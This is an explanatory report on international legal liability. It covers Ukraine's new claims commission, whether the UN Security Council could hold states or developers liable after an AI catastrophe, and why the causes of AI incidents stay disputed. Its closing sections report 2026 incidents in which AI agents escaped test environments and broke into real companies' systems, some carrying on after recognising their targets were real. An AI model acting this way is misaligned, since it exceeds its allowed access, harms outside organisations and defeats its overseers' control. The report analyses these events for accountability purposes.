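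Ukraine's supporters turned first to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 2 March 2022 the Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5. On 14 November, in Resolution ES-11/5, it recognised that Russia must bear the legal consequences of its wrongful acts, including making reparation. It also recognised the need for an international reparation mechanism and recommended creating a register of damage.

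The vote on Resolution ES-11/5 was 94 to 14, with 73 abstentions. India, which abstained, questioned whether an Assembly resolution was a legally valid basis for a reparation process. Nearly fifty fewer states supported reparations than had condemned the invasion eight months earlier, so condemning an invasion evidently does not guarantee support for a compensation scheme.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that had expelled Russia in March 2022, created the register in May 2023. People can file claims online themselves, whereas the Sri Lankan driver would have had to go through a government to claim at the UNCC. *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that the register had received 210,000 claims by late November 2026.

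Like the Vienna register, this register only collects claims and checks whether they are eligible, but the states behind this one planned from the beginning to add a body that could decide them. They adopted the treaty for that body in The Hague on 16 December 2025. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office published the text as *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2026).

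Under the Convention, panels of three commissioners will examine claims and recommend awards. A governing body of nine to fifteen member states will then approve the recommendations or send them back. This resembles the UNCC's procedure, except that Russia and Ukraine may not vote on claims if they sit on the governing body. The Commission will cover damage from 24 February 2022 onwards. Ukraine's earlier losses from the fighting that began in its eastern regions in 2014 are excluded, although the members may later amend the Convention to include them.

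The Convention allows panels to group claims, although Völkerrechtsblog describes it as choosing individual review over mass adjudication. The governing body will write the rules on procedure and evidence, so it could also adopt fixed sums like the UNCC's.

### What article 3(4) settles

Article 3(4) of the Convention takes the place of paragraph 16. It requires the Commission to work "on the basis that" Russia is responsible under international law for all damage, loss or injury caused by its wrongful acts.

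By itself, this settles very little, because every state already has that responsibility under the International Law Commission's articles. Paragraph 16 named the unlawful act, but article 3(4) refers only to Russia's "internationally wrongful acts", so the commissioners still need to know which acts those are.

Article 3(1) partly answers this. It covers damage from Russia's wrongful acts, "including its aggression in violation of the Charter of the United Nations". A panel therefore does not have to decide whether the invasion was lawful, just as the UNCC did not have to decide whether Iraq's invasion of Kuwait was. But article 3(1) also covers "any violations" of humanitarian and human rights law, and "any" leaves open whether a violation occurred in a particular case.

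Suppose a man from Kherson claims that guards tortured him in a detention centre during the Russian occupation. If he relies on a violation of human rights law, he has to show that the torture happened and that the guards' conduct was legally attributable to Russia. He may need to prove less if the panel accepts that the torture resulted from the invasion. The UNCC made proof easier in a similar way when it treated hostage-taking as one of the circumstances that made a loss direct.

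Causation can also be difficult when the aggression is the only wrongful act. If Ukrainian air defences hit a Russian missile over Kharkiv and the wreckage destroyed a family's flat, the family would recover under the UNCC's rules because the damage came from military operations by either side. Under the approach the arbitrators took to Eritrea, it would matter whether Russia should have foreseen such damage, which it obviously should have. A Kharkiv shop that closes because its customers have moved abroad is a harder case, and the two approaches could easily produce different results.

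The Convention has no list of circumstances like the one in the UNCC's Decision 7, and article 3 does not limit compensation to "direct" loss. The governing body will have to write standards for evidence, valuation and compensation, and nobody can say how far Russia's liability extends until it does.

Under Article 3(4), the commissioners therefore do not have to hold a trial about the invasion, but they must still do most of the work that paragraph 16 left to the UNCC. For claims that do not rest on the aggression, they have more to do than the UNCC had.

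### Whether it can bind Russia

Russia has not agreed to the Convention, and under article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. UN members have promised to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but Russia has made no such promise to the members of this Commission.

The drafters told the Commission what to assume while it works, which states can do for a body they have created themselves. They seem to have been careful not to declare that Russia "is liable", the words the Security Council used about Iraq.

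They were equally careful to limit how far the Commission's decisions bind. The decisions are final under article 3(5), and article 18 rules out any appeal. Article 3(6) requires members to treat a decision as settling all factual and legal questions about a claim, but only "so far as the operation of the Commission is concerned". France, for example, could not reopen an award inside the Commission, but this article would not require a French judge hearing a separate lawsuit about the same missile strike to accept the Commission's findings.

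Russia may still owe reparation. If the invasion was unlawful, that duty arose under general international law in February 2022 and did not depend on a treaty. The Convention's members can reasonably say that article 3(4) only restates the duty, much as the Security Council "reaffirmed" Iraq's. But Russia denies that it acted unlawfully, and the members have no authority to decide that question for it.

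Article 75 of the Vienna Convention, the exception for aggressor states, is much less helpful to a defender of the Convention than it would be if the Security Council had ordered measures against the aggressor. The General Assembly only made recommendations, and article 75 does not itself create an obligation to pay.

Judging a state in its absence is also a problem. Since 1954 the International Court of Justice has refused to decide cases that would require it to rule first on the responsibility of a state that had not consented. The Convention calls the new Commission an "administrative body", which may be partly an attempt to avoid this objection. The UN Secretary-General had described the UNCC similarly, and Graefrath's reply that such work is largely judicial also applies to the new Commission.

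Russia's absence also affects the fairness of the procedure. The Convention provides for "appropriate procedural safeguards" but gives Russia no right to answer individual claims unless it joins. Iraq at least received summary reports and, in large cases, the documents. The governing body could still let Russia comment, and would be wise to, because untested awards will be easier for Russia to dismiss and harder to defend in later negotiations.

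### The terms for Russia to join

Russia may join the Convention at any time, but article 28 requires it to make a declaration with three parts:

- It accepts responsibility for the damage its wrongful acts have caused in or against Ukraine, including its aggression.
- It agrees to honour the Commission's decisions on compensation and to provide the money to pay the awards, "or some other amount agreed to by Ukraine".
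- It agrees to reimburse the other members for the cost of running the Commission.

If Russia joined, it would itself acknowledge the responsibility that the members now assume it has, and joining would remove most of the legal doubts about consent. Other members can leave with a year's notice, but Russia would have to wait ten years or until the treaty ends.

The phrase "some other amount" means that Ukraine could agree in peace talks to a lump sum smaller than the total of the awards, and Russia would still meet the condition. Claimants might then receive only part of what the Commission awarded them. Iraq had no comparable way to negotiate the total.

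Russia seems to have little reason to join while it is still fighting, or after a ceasefire that leaves it in a strong position. Iraq accepted Resolution 687 after a military defeat and under an embargo, whereas Russia has suffered no such defeat and can veto any Council embargo.

Under article 21, the other members expect Russia to fund the compensation and have no duty to fund it themselves. Claimants cannot enforce an award in a member's courts unless that member's law expressly permits it. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, but the Convention does not give the Commission any right to that money. The Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2026), a set of questions and answers, describes a compensation fund as a future step and says the interested parties are still exploring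 how to finance it.

### The judgment of July 2025

Claimants before the new Commission will be able to use some court findings. On 9 July 2025, in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands, the European Court of Human Rights found Russia responsible for widespread human rights violations in Ukraine. The violations included killings of civilians, torture, forced labour, looting and the transfer of children to Russia. The Court left compensation for later.

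This judgment is legally stronger against Russia than article 3(4), because Russia had accepted the Court's jurisdiction by joining the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court could rule on events up to 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party. But Russia did not take part in the final stages of the case, and under a law it passed in June 2022 it does not carry out the Court's newer judgments.

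The Court also ruled on Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Either Russian soldiers or separatist fighters had fired the missile. The Court did not decide which, but it held Russia responsible for the acts of both. A court can therefore hold a state responsible without identifying the culprit, provided that the conduct of every plausible culprit is attributable to that state. The looting of the Sri Lankan driver's flat was different, because the looters could have been Iraqi soldiers or neighbours with no connection to Iraq.

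The judgment will be useful to the Commission mainly in claims based on violations of human rights law. Article 19 of the Convention requires panels to take relevant international judgments into account "as appropriate". The man from Kherson could point to the Court's finding that Russian forces had systematically tortured detainees, but he would still have to show that he was one of their victims.

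The Court's judgment leaves the Commission with two large gaps. First, the Commission's mandate begins on 24 February 2022 and the Court's findings end on 16 September 2022, so they overlap for less than seven months. The downing of MH17 is outside the mandate. Second, the Court applied the human rights convention, so its judgment does not take the place of a binding ruling that Russia violated the UN Charter by invading. Ukraine tried to challenge the invasion at the International Court of Justice through the Genocide Convention, but in February 2024 that court held that it had no jurisdiction over whether Russia's use of force was lawful.

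### How long an answer takes

The Security Council declared Iraq liable far sooner than other institutions have managed in comparable disputes:

| Claims process | Who decided on responsibility | Time from the start of the harm to that decision | Binding on the respondent? | Compensation awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNCC | Security Council | 8 months | Yes | $52.4 billion |
| Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, on starting the war | Five arbitrators | 7 years and 7 months | Yes, by consent | $174 million to Ethiopia, for all its claims |
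| Register for the wall | International Court of Justice, in an advisory opinion | About 2 years | No | None |
| Commission for Ukraine | The states that adopted the Convention | Nearly 3 years and 10 months | Not unless Russia joins | None |

The figure for Eritrea and Ethiopia slightly overstates how long the arbitrators took, because it includes the two and a half years before the governments created the Commission. But the arbitrators still took four years from the filing of the claims to decide who had unlawfully started the war, and almost four more to set the damages.

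In Ukraine's case, the delay came mainly from negotiating a treaty, and getting governments to ratify it is taking more time. Uncertainty about the facts played little part, since the General Assembly condemned the invasion within a week.

The Convention needs 25 ratifications, and the ratifying signatories must together account for at least half of the register's 2025 budget. ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026) reports that 40 states and the European Union had signed by 1 October 2026, and that nine of those states and the EU had ratified. About ten more countries had told Ukraine that they planned to complete ratification soon.

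Most of the early ratifications came from smaller states. At the end of August, the Dutch government's treaty database listed Estonia, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Sweden, Ukraine and the EU (Verdragenbank, *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine*). Germany's membership would do more to meet the budget condition. Its parliament approved the Convention in October, according to *Бундестаг схвалив участь Німеччини в Міжнародній компенсаційній комісії для України* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform.

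*War compensations for Ukrainians* (Naiduk, 2026) reported in September that Ukrainians had received no compensation after more than four years of war. According to ZMINA, Ukraine's representative to the Council of Europe, Mykola Tochytskyi, told its parliamentary assembly that trust in the system would not grow until people saw a first real payment.

The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. Even if the remaining governments ratified before the end of December 2026, the Commission could not exist before 1 April 2027. Its member states would then have up to a year to hold their first meeting.

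## Whether the Council could make such a finding after an AI catastrophe

In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent built by the American company OpenAI had accessed a government database of health statistics. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) mentions the incident, which was not a catastrophe. A much worse incident could easily involve the same kinds of parties: a foreign victim, a private developer, and the developer's home state, which can veto any Security Council resolution.

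If a state openly used AI to attack its neighbour, the Security Council could declare it liable, much as it declared Iraq liable in paragraph 16 of Resolution 687. It almost certainly would not declare the United States or China liable for an accident at one of their companies. One reason is that the law limits when a state is responsible for a company's conduct, but even if the law made such a finding easier, the state concerned would probably veto the resolution.

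### When a company's conduct counts as a state's

The United States would be responsible for what OpenAI's agent did only if the rules of legal attribution treated the company's conduct as its own. Four of the 2001 articles of the International Law Commission matter most here:

| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | An AI case that would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs | An army unit uses an AI system to disable another country's power grid |
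| 5 | Bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, while they are exercising it | A company with legal powers to police a border uses AI to decide whom to detain |
| 8 | People acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | An intelligence agency hires a developer to break into a foreign ministry's computers |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | A government endorses a company's attack on a rival country and keeps it going |

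An ordinary commercial developer meets none of these conditions. It is not a state organ, and a government contract does not make it one. Article 8 looks more promising, but the International Court of Justice reads it narrowly. In 2007 the Court considered whether Serbia was responsible for the genocide that Bosnian Serb forces committed at Srebrenica in 1995. Although Serbia had given those forces money and weapons, the Court required proof that Serbia had instructed them or had effective control over the operation in which the killings took place, and it did not find that proof. By this standard, buying a developer's products or helping it get chips and electricity does not make a government responsible for the developer's accidents.

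Claimants would have to show that a government controlled the particular conduct that caused the harm. Foreign governments might argue that China controls its AI companies more closely than the United States does, but even state ownership is not enough by itself.

Article 11 rarely helps after an accident, because the government has strong reasons to disown it. By contrast, after students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to keep the hostages. The Court held that this made the occupation Iran's own act. It also held Iran responsible for the period before the endorsement, because the authorities had done nothing to protect the embassy.

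### A state's own failure to prevent harm

The United States or China could be responsible in a similar way for an AI catastrophe that it did not cause. International law requires states to use due diligence, meaning reasonable care, to stop activities on their territory from seriously harming other states. The duty concerns effort and does not guarantee a result, so a state can fulfil it and the harm can still happen. To declare a breach, the Council would have to conclude that:

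- the government knew about the danger, or should have known
- it had the power to reduce the danger
- it did less than a reasonable government would have done

Knowledge would be fairly easy to show. On 23 September 2026 the heads of several AI companies addressed the Council. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, another American developer, said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. All five permanent members spoke at that meeting, so none could plausibly claim later that it had not been warned. The United States and China also clearly have the power to regulate companies on their own territory.

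The Council would find it harder to establish that a state had failed to regulate AI with due diligence than that Iraq had wrongly invaded Kuwait. It would have to decide what a reasonable government would have done and judge the state's laws, inspections and budgets over several years against that standard. Governments already disagree about what AI requires. At the September meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected constraining AI development with new global governance structures. A state accused of lax regulation could also point out that most other states had done no more.

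Agreed standards would make it much easier for the Council to declare a breach. If states had promised to have every powerful model tested before release, and one of them let a company skip the test, the Council could check that without first debating how much regulation is enough.

How far the duty extends to digital harm is also unsettled. States have agreed not to knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving computers, but Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) explains that this is one of eleven voluntary norms. The norm is also poorly suited to accidents, because a company that loses control of its AI system may harm people abroad without any state having committed a wrongful act.

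The best support for a broader duty is a July 2025 opinion on climate change, in which the International Court of Justice advised that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate greenhouse gas emissions by private companies. The opinion does not bind states and concerns a different kind of harm, but its reasoning could extend to states that fail to regulate AI developers. A government that wanted the Council to act would cite it.

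A breach would not automatically lead to compensation. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide, but it awarded Bosnia no money for this because Bosnia had not shown that the killings would have been averted if Serbia had complied. After an AI catastrophe, claimants might have to prove that a stricter American licensing law would have stopped a particular accident. That would be much harder than proving that Iraq's invasion drove workers from a building site in Kuwait.

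Failure to warn of a known danger is a simpler case, which the Court dealt with in 1949. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The Court did not establish who had laid the mines, but held that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. Albania had to compensate Britain. Suppose a government learns that a dangerous AI system has escaped from a laboratory on its territory and says nothing for a week while the system spreads through foreign hospitals. The Council could condemn the government's silence without settling how governments should regulate AI, although compensation might cover only the harm that a prompt warning would have prevented.

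### Could the Council declare a company liable?

If the Council named the developer because the home state is hard to reach, it might have no existing liability to "reaffirm". Paragraph 16 declared Iraq liable "under international law", and Iraq had broken a rule of international law that bound it. A company whose system causes a disaster may have been negligent under national law without breaking any international rule. The Council would then have to create the liability, which is roughly what Koppe thought it had done to Iraq.

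The Council has acted against private bodies. In 1993 it imposed an arms and fuel embargo on UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement, and in 2009 its sanctions committee on North Korea listed three North Korean firms, whose assets other states then had to freeze. But such sanctions are meant to stop a danger or change behaviour. Frozen money still belongs to the firm, and the freeze gives victims no right to it. The Council seems never to have declared that a company owed compensation.

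Enforcing such a declaration would also be awkward. Article 25 of the UN Charter binds UN members, so the Council would have to order states to make the company pay through their own legal systems, and courts might resist. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled EU measures freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the Al Barakaat International Foundation. The Council had required the freeze, but the court held that the EU had given neither of them a fair chance to contest it. A developer told to pay billions of dollars without a hearing would have at least as strong a complaint.

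The Council could take a more modest but still useful step by ordering states to freeze enough of the developer's assets to keep them available for claimants, and leaving a court to decide what the developer owed.

### Threats to the peace without a culprit

To use Chapter VII, the Council would first have to find at least a threat to the peace. After an AI catastrophe, this requirement would probably not be the main obstacle. Security Council Report describes such findings as political rather than strictly legal, and notes that the Council has made them in situations far removed from armed conflict. In 2014 the Council found that the Ebola outbreak in Africa threatened international peace and security. An AI system that shut down power and water in several countries could surely also qualify.

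The Ebola finding blamed nobody, however, and the Council can struggle to agree even when it is not assigning blame. It did not adopt a resolution on COVID-19 until 1 July 2020, more than three months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, while the United States and China argued over whether to mention the organisation. They would be unlikely to find it easier to agree on which country's company had caused an AI disaster.

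### The veto and the duty to abstain

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American, and most of their strongest foreign competitors are Chinese. France has Mistral, and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London. Four of the five permanent members might therefore have to vote on the conduct of companies based in their own countries, or on their own failure to supervise them.

The Council's response to the shooting down of Iran Air flight 655 suggests what its members would do after an AI catastrophe. On 3 July 1988 an American warship over the Persian Gulf mistook the airliner for a fighter jet and fired at it, killing all 290 people on board. Nobody disputed who had fired. In Resolution 616, which the United States voted for, the Council expressed "deep distress" and offered its condolences but did not declare the United States liable. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay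 the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting liability.

Article 27(3) of the Charter requires a party to a dispute, including a permanent member, to abstain from voting. The rule covers only decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and decisions encouraging states to settle local disputes through regional bodies. The Council adopted Resolution 687 under Chapter VII, where the rule does not apply, so a permanent member in Iraq's position could have vetoed it.

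Suppose an American company's AI system shut down Australian hospitals, and Australia accused the United States of failing to regulate the company. If Australia brought the matter to the Council as a dispute under Chapter VI, the United States would have to abstain. The Council could then recommend that the United States pay compensation, or that the two governments go to the International Court of Justice. But the United States could reject the recommendation. A party to a dispute generally has to abstain only when the outcome will not bind it.

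Britain brought the Corfu Channel dispute to the Council in 1947 and, following article 27(3), did not vote on a draft resolution that said Albania must have known about the mines. The Soviet Union vetoed the draft. The Council then recommended that the two countries take the case to the Court, and they did. So requiring a party to abstain does not stop another party's ally from vetoing a finding, but a recommendation can still lead to a binding judgment if both governments cooperate.

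States have also largely ignored the rule for decades. Russia voted on a draft resolution about its own invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Norway's ambassador complained that it should have abstained. In an AI case, the United States could also argue that it was not a party to the dispute because the real dispute was between Australia and a private company.

The veto would not protect every developer. A company in a country with no vote on the Council and no ally willing to veto for it would be far more exposed, especially if its system had harmed the United States or China. The Council would still have to identify something unlawful that the country had done.

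### What the UN has done about AI

The Council has discussed AI fairly often. Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023, the United States convened another in December 2024, and South Korea held the first open debate in September 2025. But according to Security Council Report, by March 2026 the Council had adopted only one text specifically about technology, a presidential statement of October 2024 in which it promised to take scientific advances into account more systematically. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a joint statement on AI that four members issued on their own at the end of 2025.

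France convened the September 2026 meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, after several incidents. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They carried out about 17,600 actions over five days. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that agents had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human".

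The permanent members drew different conclusions. Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) reports that:

- France wanted states to write common rules at the UN and set up a global system for governing AI.
- Britain called for safety, transparency from companies, and better protection against accidents.
- China called for more international cooperation and for equal attention to development and security.
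- The United States said that rapid progress was no reason to pause.
- Russia said that states should decide at national level how to keep humans in control of AI.

The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). China is more open to a role for the UN, and the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. But China might still refuse to let the Council judge a Chinese company.

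These disagreements also make it unlikely that the Council would set up an AI equivalent of the UNCC. *Aware but Unwired*, a report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, concludes that the permanent members do not currently agree enough to create even a dedicated body or agenda item on AI-enabled conflict. It argues that the Council was designed for identifiable actors and attributable conduct, and that AI often involves neither. This overstates the contrast a little, since states disguised their role in attacks long before AI. But the Council has done little when states have disputed who was behind digital harm.

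A large cyberattack hit Georgia's government, courts and media in October 2019. Council members discussed it in private in March 2020. Estonia, Britain and the United States then told reporters that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Russia denied this, and the Council as a whole made no statement.

Outside the Council, the UN has made more progress on expertise. In 2025 the General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has published an account of the Hugging Face incident. It can assess evidence for governments, which would help after a catastrophe, but it has no power to decide who is liable.

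On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. The next day he told the Council that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He compared them to the makers of aircraft and medicines, and warned against letting AI become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability". His framework would include common baselines for the most advanced systems, which the Council would need to judge a state's due diligence. But the framework does not exist yet, and the Secretary-General cannot make states agree to it.

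### The Paris Call

Two weeks earlier, a smaller group had come closer to addressing compensation. President Macron of France hosted a meeting on 9 November 2026 that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (full text in Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). In it, governments recognise the need for laws that "clarify responsibilities and accountability in case of large-scale damages", including when the harm crosses borders, in order to protect the people affected and offer AI companies legal certainty.

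*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as the signatory countries. The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and several smaller companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list, though the American Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

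The signatories did not say who should pay, and they did not create a fund. The declaration is not a treaty, so a claims body could not rely on it as a finding. Its main value for claimants is that two of the leading American developers have accepted, in general terms, that actors in the AI industry should be accountable according to their role. A company could still argue that its own role in a catastrophe had been small.

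### Cases in which a finding is possible

The closest match to Iraq would be a state using AI as a weapon. An army is a state organ under article 4, whatever tools it uses, and the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the Charter's rules on force apply to any weapon. If a government openly used an AI system to destroy its neighbour's power stations, the Council could declare the state liable in almost the same words as paragraph 16, provided that no permanent member vetoed the resolution. The resolution would probably not mention the company that built the system.

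The Council might only condemn the attack, or do nothing, if the attacking state denied everything, as Russia did over Georgia, or admitted that the system was its own but said the system had attacked without orders. Lawyers disagree about whether a state that uses force by mistake violates the Charter's ban on force, so some Council members would have a defensible reason to call the event an accident.

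**A state accepts responsibility.** A government can bind itself by a clear public declaration. It could admit that it had failed to supervise a developer, or adopt the developer's conduct as its own under article 11. That would establish liability whether or not the Council acted, though the Council might still be useful for setting up a claims body and a fund.

Canada came close to this in the 1930s, when fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia were damaging farms across the border in Washington State. It agreed to pay $350,000 for past damage and to let a tribunal decide what it owed for the rest. It did not have to claim that the smelter was a state organ. Such agreements are easier to reach when the damage is limited. After a catastrophe that caused trillions of dollars in damage, a government would be much more likely to offer humanitarian payments without admitting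 liability, as the United States did over flight 655, and a later claims body would then have no admission to rely on.

The General Assembly could make the finding instead, since no state has a veto there. Since 2022 it has had to meet within ten working days whenever a permanent member casts a veto in the Council. It could state that the United States or China had failed in its duties and must make reparation, as it did with Russia. That would condemn the state but not bind it, because the Assembly can only recommend. The Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion or recommend a register of damage. Even condemnation would need a majority, and many governments that depend on American or Chinese technology might abstain.

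An AI catastrophe might be grave enough to change votes on the Council, which can act fast when its members are frightened. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it unanimously ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. If an AI catastrophe killed people in many countries, the Council might order states to shut down certain systems, preserve records or admit inspectors, but none of these orders would make anyone liable.

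Members might also agree to an investigation before they knew whom the investigators would blame. In 2015 the Council unanimously created a body to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. Its investigators held the Syrian government responsible for several attacks, and in 2017 Russia vetoed the extension of their mandate.

The Council could declare the United States or China liable before claims are heard only if the accused government voted for the resolution or abstained. It might do so if its own citizens were among the main victims and it wanted to keep the other governments' cooperation. But such a government would already be close to accepting responsibility, and could probably get better terms by negotiating directly with the states whose people had suffered.

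## Why the cause of an AI catastrophe may stay disputed

Before the Security Council or anyone else could hold a government or company liable for an AI catastrophe, investigators would have to work out what had happened. That was simple in Kuwait because Iraq's army invaded openly. AI incidents can be hard to explain, even for a developer with detailed records of what its model did. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic blamed a series of break-ins mainly on a faulty test setup, but six weeks later it put much more of the blame on its models.

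### The break-ins of 2026

Developers test how good a model is at hacking before they release it, usually by giving it a fictional company to attack on a closed network. In several tests in 2026, the network was connected to the internet by mistake, and models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real companies. All of these tests involved the same outside testing company, Irregular.

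Anthropic did not notice the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests when they happened. It started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two affected organisations it had reached had not detected anything either.

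The search missed a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic staff had found it in August while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Google's model entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular told the developers concerned in late July, and Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Meta confirmed a similar incident in early August and promised a full account once it had the facts. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris, who was surprised that the developers had not been watching their models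 in real time.

Meta and Anthropic at first put most of the blame on the test setup. Meta's spokesperson attributed its incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, so the models had some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise.

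Irregular accepted part of the blame. It said "human oversight" was the reason it had given one fictional company a name that matched a real company's web address, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. But a person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which makes it harder to say whose mistake the open connection was.

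In September Anthropic revised its view. It now thought its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also regretted making strong claims about what the models believed from what they had written. Its staff had replayed parts of the most serious incident, involving a model called Claude Mythos 5, and added signs that the systems were real. The model's written reasoning changed, but its behaviour hardly did. It mostly stopped only when told outright in a message that it was on the public internet.

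Two other cases support the revised view. Google's model stopped once it recognised that it had entered real companies' systems, Sabin reports, whereas another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and carried on. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access on purpose in its tests, so an accidental connection cannot explain the 19 unsanctioned actions it found against real people and organisations. It traced 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to an OpenAI model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

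The setup also mattered. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had disabled some safeguards and had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Anthropic still believes that its own incidents would not have happened on a properly closed network. Both explanations can be true, because the break-ins needed both an open connection and a model that would use it. People can therefore agree on every recorded event and still disagree about what caused the harm.

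### Why these cases were easy

Anthropic had a record of each run, including the model's written reasoning, and chose to publish its conclusions. It knew which model had acted and what instructions the model had received. The damage was small compared with a catastrophe, and the companies involved already worked together.

Anthropic published evidence that a claimant's lawyer could use against it. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one without certain exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits, partly because employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour, although it could not find a single root cause. A company facing claims for billions of dollars would be much less likely to volunteer such a statement.

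Outside investigators also depended on a developer's cooperation after the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report spending six days in total at OpenAI's offices. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, when earlier accounts had suggested one or two. OpenAI could redact their report, but the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they marked.

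### Tracing harm back to its source

Factual attribution for AI involves several questions, and different people hold the evidence for each. Some of that evidence is in a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

| Question | Evidence that could settle it | Who holds it | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system acted? | The model's outputs, matched with the victim's logs | The company running the model; the victim | The model ran on private computers |
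| Which copy was it, and who ran it? | Account, payment and cloud records | Developers, cloud companies, banks | A stolen account, expired records or a downloaded copy |
| Who instructed or altered it? | Instructions, training data, the weights of the version used | The operator; any firm that modified the model | Someone deleted the version, or the instruction came from another agent |
| Why did it cause harm? | Training and test records, access settings, attempts to reproduce the behaviour | Everyone involved, including the victim | Nobody kept the exact setup, or experts disagree about the results |

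The victim of an AI attack may be able to find out little about the system that attacked it. Hugging Face's staff had a detailed log of the attack on the company and used AI to reconstruct it in hours. But *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face dated 16 July, reports that the company still did not know which model was responsible, or even whether the attacker had used a model on a developer's servers or one whose weights anyone could download.

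OpenAI had the records to identify the cause of the Hugging Face incident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an alert on the company's own network on 19 July led its staff to the agents' activity, which they connected to Hugging Face the next day. If a private individual had run a downloaded model, no developer would have had those records.

A developer may be able to rule out its own model without being able to identify the one that was used. In May 2026 Google found an attack program that it believed AI had helped to develop, but it did not think its own Gemini models had been involved (Gülen, 2026, *Google detects AI-assisted cyber exploit before mass attack*). Any other capable model could still have been involved.

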